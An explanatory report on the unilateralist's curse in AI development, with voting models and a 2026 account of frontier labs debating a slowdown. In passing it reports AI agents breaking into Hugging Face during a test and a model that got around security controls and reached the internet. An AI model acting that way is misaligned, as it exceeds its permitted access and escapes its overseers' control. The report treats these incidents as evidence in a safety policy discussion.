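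The remaining remedy is to defer in action without deferring in belief. Their slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought." A could go on believing that its release is safe enough and still hold the model back because the group is against it. Even an arbitrary rule would remove the bias towards action. If only the tallest person able to take a step may decide on it, the number of other people who could have taken it no longer matters. Nobody is likely to adopt that rule, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest three better ones:

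- Follow existing laws and customs, if everyone's following them would lift the curse.
- Promote a majority vote among those able to take the step, and accept the result.
- If no vote is possible, act only if you think a majority would have voted in favour.

Laws are easy to accept, but a country's laws apply only within its borders. If each country sets its own rules for AI, the one with the most favourable opinion of a risky system is the most likely to allow it, and the curse reappears among governments. Groups can also create a procedure where none exists. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. They kept to this until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

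If developers defer in what they do but not in what they believe, their opinions stay independent, so a vote among five of them still counts five opinions rather than one.

### What if some developers judge better than others?

The main model assumes that every agent is equally accurate, but AI developers may differ a lot. In an example invented for this report, five developers estimate the value of a step with independent errors that follow a bell curve. B is the best judge, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A, C and D each have a standard deviation of 1, and E, the worst, has 2. The table shows how often at least one developer takes the step under different rules.

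| Who decides | Step worth −1 | Step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer that favours it | 60% | 100% |
| E, the worst judge | 31% | 69% |
| A developer picked at random | 16% | 84% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| B, the best judge | 2% | 98% |

If everyone acts alone, B's good judgment does almost nothing to prevent a harmful step. B will nearly always refuse to take it, but E or one of the others will often take it. B's judgment helps only if the others let B's opinion have some influence on what they do.

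A majority vote does nearly as well as letting B decide, and nobody has to know that B is the best judge. If the developers appointed a judge instead, they might choose the wrong company. If they chose E, they would take the harmful step 31% of the time. Appointing a judge would be better than a majority vote only if they were more than 98.5% sure of choosing B rather than E. Even if the only possible mistake were to choose A, C or D, they would have to be about 97% sure. Developers have such poor evidence about one another's judgment that they could hardly be that confident.

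*More, better or different?* (2024) explains that a group with mixed competence can make more accurate majority decisions than a uniform group with the same average, because the strong members help more than the weak ones hurt. In this example, the five developers are right about the harmful step 84% of the time on average, and their majority is wrong 2.7% of the time. If each developer were right 84% of the time, the majority would be wrong 3.3% of the time.

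A weighted vote is better still if the developers know their accuracies. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman showed that a weighted vote is the most accurate procedure when people judge independently and the two answers start out equally likely. Someone who is right with probability p gets a weight of

w = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

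Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gives the example of two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is less often than one of the strong voters alone. A weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the weaker voters break the tie when the two strong ones disagree.

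For the five developers, the weights are about 3.8 for B, 1.7 each for A, C and D, and 0.8 for E. B's vote decides the result unless A, C and D all disagree with it, and E's vote never changes the result. The group takes the harmful step 1.3% of the time. If the group confused B with E and swapped their weights, the figure would be 13%, which is much better than letting E decide but much worse than a simple majority.

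### When a simple majority isn't enough

If B were a far better judge than the others, the developers should try harder to identify B. Suppose B's standard deviation were 0.25 instead of 0.5. B would then favour the harmful step only about once in 30,000 cases, but the majority would still favour it 2.4% of the time, because the other four can outvote B however good its judgment is.

Shared errors are a more likely problem. Suppose A, C and D rely on the same test and always reach the same verdict. They are a majority by themselves, so the group takes the harmful step whenever the test is wrong. That happens 16% of the time, about seven times as often as B makes the mistake. Secret ballots wouldn't help, because the three companies share the error without influencing one another.

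*Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how much information such a group provides. If J judges have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth

J ÷ [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five developers are worth 1.7 independent ones and twenty are worth 1.9. No number of them would be worth more than two.

On some questions the shared evidence misleads nearly everyone, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If five developers each have a 40% chance of being right about a deceptive model, their majority has a 32% chance. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) rejects the idea that a huge group is practically infallible, but still finds it plausible that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

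A simple majority also gives equal weight to the two possible mistakes, though they aren't equally bad for AI companies. A 5% limit makes sense if a catastrophe would be 19 times as bad as a safe release would be good. Suppose half of all proposed steps are good, with a value of 1, and the other half are bad, with a value of −19. Each developer reports only whether it thinks the step is good or bad, with the same accuracy as before.

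| Votes needed | Bad steps taken | Good steps taken | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 100% | −5.18 |
| Three | 2.7% | 97% | +0.23 |
| Four | 0.2% | 82% | +0.39 |
| Five | 0.003% | 40% | +0.20 |

The developers do best to require four votes out of five, which is also better than leaving the decision to B (+0.27). Unanimity becomes the best of these rules only if a bad step is more than about 240 times as bad as a good step is good. More generally, a theorem in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) shows that whether a group should use a simple majority, a weighted or larger one, or a single expert depends on its members' competence and the decision maker's preferences.

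However, the developers should avoid counting the severity of a catastrophe twice. If each developer votes against any release with a risk above 5%, its vote already accounts for that severity. Also requiring four votes to approve a release could make the group more cautious than any member intended.

### Don't rational developers already correct for this?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the mathematics of the curse but argues that the curse assumes irrational agents, which people often forget. If A understands its situation, it won't simply act on its own opinion. A's choice makes a difference only if nobody else would take the step, so A should suppose that the others have all decided against it and ask whether its own favourable opinion is good enough to outweigh theirs.

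A developer usually should not act on its own judgment while others still disagree. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes agents who each see a light, green for a good step or red for a bad one, that is right 75% of the time. Suppose there are five agents, and good and bad steps are equally common. If agent A sees green and the other four see red, the chance that the step is good is only about 4%. But if every agent reasoned this way and did not act, their inaction would not show which light they had seen, so A would have no reason to assume that the other four saw red.

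The best policy for five identical agents who can't communicate is for each to act on a green light only some of the time, with a probability of about 43% in this example. Here is how that policy compares with others.

| Policy | Chance of taking a bad step | Chance of missing a good step |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on every green light | 76% | 0.1% |
| Everyone acts on 43% of green lights | 43% | 14% |
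| One agent decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% |

Rational agents make fewer mistakes than naive ones, but they would do slightly better by letting any one of them decide, and far better by voting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* also describes a majority vote as a great improvement. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proves that when identical agents with the same goals find their best shared policy, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. He adds that they could plausibly do better if somebody gave them different roles, as the table shows.

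So the objection shows that the curse isn't inevitable, but developers still need to cooperate. A company's board is also unlikely to decide on a release by rolling dice, or to trust its rivals to do so.

### When it matters who takes the step

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Developer A might argue instead that if it holds back, developer B will release a similar model with weaker safeguards, so the world is better off if A goes first.

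*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which this reasoning makes things worse. If a developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, then the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the less it needs to gain from going first to make racing worthwhile. The paper calls this a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but it seems to be a different problem. In the original curse, the most optimistic agent acts because it underestimates the harm. In the race, the two developers could agree exactly about how bad a catastrophe would be and still both rush, because each thinks it is the more careful one.

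The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in a similar position in 1939, when he realized that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build the bomb, so he told a colleague, which started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

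A vote on whether the model is safe wouldn't answer A's argument, which also depends on what B will do if A waits and whether A is really the more careful developer. A is a poor judge of whether it is more careful than B, since it would be ranking itself, but it could at least ask B what B would do.

### What about dissenters who were right?

The principle of conformity seems to imply that some people we admire acted wrongly. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have lost a vote among them. The 2013 paper acknowledges that the principle could also seem to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls such implications embarrassing.

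Bostrom and colleagues reply that dissenters perhaps fail more often than they succeed, but we may remember the successes better because they are more spectacular. This is plausible, though they offer no count of successes or failures. They also argue that the curse could be real even if lone action has done more good than harm so far. People in the past may have been far too obedient, in which case the curse helped by offsetting their obedience.

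In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider whether defying authority to pursue science was a bad policy and humanity was just lucky that it turned out well. Luck could explain even many successes because the bets weren't independent. Everyone who defied authority to pursue science was in effect betting that science would turn out well, and that single bet succeeded. If luck is the explanation, we should adopt the principle of conformity now. But if the unilateralist's curse was offsetting a habit of obedience that still exists, the principle could make things worse.

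*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressure to conform is as strong as ever, and that people still go along with the group out of loyalty, fear of punishment, or a need for funding and promotion. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among its examples of people who resisted that pressure, and says that people who oppose an action should point to specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule against acting alone. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but claims that people already understand the dangers there.

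This objection is much stronger for an AI company's employees than for the company. An engineer who thinks her employer is hiding a danger faces all the pressures the essay lists. But a company with a finished model has customers and investors who want it released, and rivals who may release theirs first. AI developers also disagree about the dangers, so the essay's exception doesn't clearly cover them.

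Many admired dissenters also faced opponents who weren't trying to serve the common good, as a reader points out in a comment on the essay. The officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret, for example, had their own reasons. A could say the same of B if B opposed the release only to catch up. Even then, the curse wouldn't be a reason for A to trust itself, because A has commercial interests too. The 2013 paper notes that if agents are biased towards optimism, even a single agent may be likely to take a harmful step.

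Another commenter on the essay suggests a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, since A may keep arguing publicly that the others are wrong. Galileo did not have this option because the Church forbade him to argue for his view.

### Where society already has protections

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, even though many other researchers are competing to find drugs, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangerous ones. Markets likewise need entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless. Each entrepreneur will probably fail, but society gains from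 the few who succeed.

He argued that the curse matters most where such protections are missing, as with small chances of disaster, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He wrote that future AI would involve all three. He also warned that governments are unlikely to ban a harmful product from a large technology company once it has become very popular.

On this view, A should ask what would happen after a mistaken release. If A runs the model on its own computers, it may be able to withdraw the model when the first problems appear, but if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anybody can keep a copy. Bostrom and colleagues agree that the curse is milder when agents can undo a step, although the damage may come before anyone notices it.

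### Who should get a vote?

The simplest option is to give a vote to everyone able to take the step. For a frontier model, that would mean a handful of companies, which are easy to identify. But this leaves out those who could have built the model and chose not to. In the earlier example of five equally competent companies, only the two that put the risk below 5% built the model. If only those two vote on the release and they haven't changed their minds, they approve it unanimously. If all five vote and apply a 5% risk limit, they reject it by three to two.

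Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone competent to judge the step, or to everyone it would affect. Competent outsiders could correct the companies' shared errors as well as their optimism. The case for including everyone affected is mainly moral. If two of three companies favour a release and almost all of the millions of people exposed to it object, it seems wrong to count only the companies' votes. But most of those people know little about AI, so their votes are better evidence of how much risk they will accept than of how large the risk is.

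When competent outsiders can't vote without learning a dangerous secret, the 2013 paper suggests that the insiders imagine how a wider group would vote if it knew the secret. A could do this for a vulnerability that it can't safely describe, though it would be tempted to imagine voters who agree with it. Showing the details to a few outsiders in confidence would be a better check.

Widening the electorate also matters because, as the 2013 paper warns, the principle could help groups that are already powerful to coordinate. The paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, which is less dangerous if its members keep leaving. If the leading AI companies voted only among themselves, they might agree to keep out competitors and claim they were doing it for safety.

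Bostrom and colleagues think it may be fair to exclude a company that wants to vote but won't accept defeat, since the others are giving up some of their freedom to act and it isn't. Excluding it might also encourage it to cooperate. In the example with five unequal developers, suppose E refuses to be bound and the other four act only if three of them agree. The chance that somebody takes the harmful step is then 31%, compared with 60% if everyone acts alone. If B refuses instead, the chance is only 5%.

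## Do AI developers defer to one another in practice?

AI developers sign joint letters, praise each other's essays and copy each other's policies, though they don't vote on each other's releases. Much of this could be mistaken for deference. In the second half of 2026 they also argued publicly about whether to slow down, which makes it possible to check who changed their mind and why.

### A test for deference

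A developer defers to a rival when it changes a belief or decision because of the rival's judgment. Suppose developer B announces that the next generation of models has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and delays its own. A week later, developer A delays its models too. A may have deferred to B, or it may have delayed for another reason.

| Explanation | What would have been enough to make A delay |
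|---|---|
| Deference | Hearing B's 20% in private, with no evidence and no promise from B |
| Shared evidence | Seeing B's test results without B's opinion of them |
| Independent agreement | A's own assessment, finished before B spoke |
| Competition | Learning that recruits or customers prefer companies that delay |
| Coordination | B's promise to delay, even if A thought the 20% was wrong |
| Public pressure or law | A demand from voters or a government |

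Several of these can be true at once, and companies rarely publish what they believed beforehand. The best clues are a company's earlier statements, the reasons it gives for changing, and whether it ever defers when it had reason to disagree.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,171 signatures in an early count and 1,324 in a later count by the blogger Simon Willison. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI progress.

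The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. Some signatories wanted more than that option. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a personal comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

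Anthropic had taken a similar position on 4 June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter less than two months later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both companies endorsed the letter.

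OpenAI's move towards Anthropic's position seems to have been a response to evidence from its own accident rather than deference. In July, before OpenAI changed its position, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said afterwards that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

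The need to coordinate explains why the employees published a joint letter. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all slowed down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. It can make a developer willing to join a slowdown without changing that developer's risk estimate. The signatories didn't need to share an estimate either, and The Decoder points out that they don't agree with one another.

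### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though without halting training. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

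Amodei had changed his mind about a pause. He still thinks one would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He wrote that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said he changed his view because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. So a rival's accident influenced him, rather than its opinion. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

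Altman replied that he agreed, and that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. He had said much the same in July, so the best explanation is that he agreed independently. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that he connected it with his own company's recent call for an industry standards body, so he too was agreeing with something close to his existing position.

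Elon Musk's reply, "Dario is right", sounds the most deferential. But Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023, long before Amodei came to support slowing down. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* also reports that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Musk later said that a slowdown in research, the main thing Amodei wanted, was unlikely, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

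It may be good that these executives weren't deferring to one another, because agreement is better evidence when people have their own reasons for it. But their opinions weren't fully independent, since Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all had the Hugging Face incident in mind or at least knew about it.

### OpenAI matches a promise

Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators desks, badges, laptops and nearly the same access as its internal risk assessors have, without waiting for anyone else to do so. Altman called this "a great idea" the same day and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

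This is the best candidate for deference in the dispute, because OpenAI made a new commitment within hours of a rival proposing it. Perhaps Altman trusted Amodei's judgment about what oversight works. But he might also have found the argument itself convincing, which would be persuasion rather than deference. Or he might have reasoned that OpenAI could hardly offer less openness than its main competitor after its agents had caused the summer's worst incident.

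Altman didn't accept everything in the essay. Amodei wanted the government to relax antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, because it might prevent companies from coordinating. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman wrote that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. They differ only slightly, since Amodei also wants companies to start setting standards before any law passes, but the difference suggests that Altman judged each proposal separately.

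Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from working together even when this would clearly make AI safer. Deference should be legally easier than coordination, because if one company reads another's published assessment, believes it and decides on its own to hold back, the two haven't agreed on anything.

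Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have kept its promise in full. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that both have let evaluators in but have not given them employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. OpenAI's shortfall doesn't reveal much about whether it was sincere when it copied the promise, because Anthropic came up with the promise and fell short too.

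### Copying to win recruits

Amodei thinks good practices spread mainly through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

If he is right, the rivals are learning what recruits want, and they would have the same reason to copy a practice they thought did nothing for safety. thezvi worries that candidates cite a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much candidates care about it.

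Competition for recruits and customers can still make AI safer, as long as those people want the right things. But when four companies adopt a practice to attract the same engineers, we learn what the engineers think of it, but not whether the companies agree.

### Safety frameworks

The clearest example of copying began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building or releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks.

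OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have deferred to Anthropic's judgment that such a document was worth having. It is much harder to argue that they deferred to its judgment of risk. A company can borrow the structure of a rival's policy and still set its own risk thresholds. OpenAI, for example, has its own "critical" tier, at which it pledged to pause until it has better controls. If OpenAI had considered Anthropic the better judge of risk, we would expect it to have adopted Anthropic's thresholds too.

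Once many companies had made the same public promise, a developer without a framework would have had to explain why. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York have since passed laws requiring published frameworks. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the California law and kept its original policy alongside it. A new framework in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence of what its publisher thinks of Anthropic.

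### A policy that depends on competitors

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards weren't good enough. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that pausing depends on its lead over competitors. The disagreement here is about whether a company should stop when others will carry on.

Under such a rule, a developer pays close attention to its rivals' progress but not to their opinions. Suppose developer A puts the risk of its next model at 8%, and its policy is to pause above 5% only if it is at least six months ahead. A carries on if its rival B is three months behind and pauses if B is nine months behind. In either case, it makes no difference whether B thinks the risk is 2% or 20%.

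The rule can be sensible. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 8% if both companies continue, 7% if only A stops and 1% if both stop. If A stops alone, it gives up its position to reduce the risk by one percentage point. But A should then care a great deal about whether B is worried too, because that would make B more likely to stop. If A considers only how close B is, it could end up racing a company that would have been glad to stop with it.

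Anthropic has since delayed a model without having a comfortable lead. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a substantial delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

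By contrast, OpenAI had delayed training in September after one of its models got around security controls and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI stopped because of its own incident and Anthropic because of its own standards, so neither explanation involves a rival's estimate of the risk.

### Two proposals on one day

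Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let the government block training or release.

A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety improves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the main difference is who decides. Amodei would rely on legislation, and OpenAI on standards agreed between companies. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

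On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that OpenAI measure progress partly by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Anthropic's Amodei welcomed the idea eight days later as a step towards a common measure of capability. This is a small example of one developer taking a rival's technical idea seriously, but it isn't yet deference, since Anthropic hasn't tied any decision to OpenAI's figures and couldn't easily check them. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

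### Those who disagree

Some critics want companies to do much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He thinks the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because other research continues. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

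Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, he and Lifland disagree mostly about what China would do; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

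Other people object to any slowdown. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that companies and officials fear losing the lead to China. President Trump answered the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* objected that Amodei's plan would hold China back and preserve an American monopoly.

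Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, supporters of open-weight models published an open letter defending a tradition of learning from existing technology and building on it. Anthropic didn't sign the letter. It replied that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. In September, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but insisted that both open and closed models must be able to thrive and that a handful of organisations must not control AI.

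This objection is serious because the companies best placed to set the pace would also gain most from keeping others out. A developer could fully accept Anthropic's estimate of the danger from open models and still publish its weights if it feared concentrated power more, so deferring on the facts wouldn't settle the disagreement.

The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more generous. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the influence of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic later raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, on 19 November. Amodei's interests give rivals a reason to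 check his evidence before relying on his word, but they don't show that he is wrong, and a delay could well cost Anthropic money.

### Could developers be deferring in private?

A board that delayed a model because it trusted a competitor's assessors more than its own would have little reason to tell its investors. Suppose developers had a 50% chance of deferring in each of five such cases, and publicly admitted it one time in ten when they did. The chance of finding no admissions would be 77%. If they admitted it half the time, the chance would be 24%. The lack of admissions is therefore weak evidence against private deference, unless companies are unusually candid about it.

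A stronger reason to doubt that developers often defer to one another is that they know so little about one another's judgments. In its November essay, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A company can't defer to a rival's risk assessment without seeing it, though it can copy what the rival announces.
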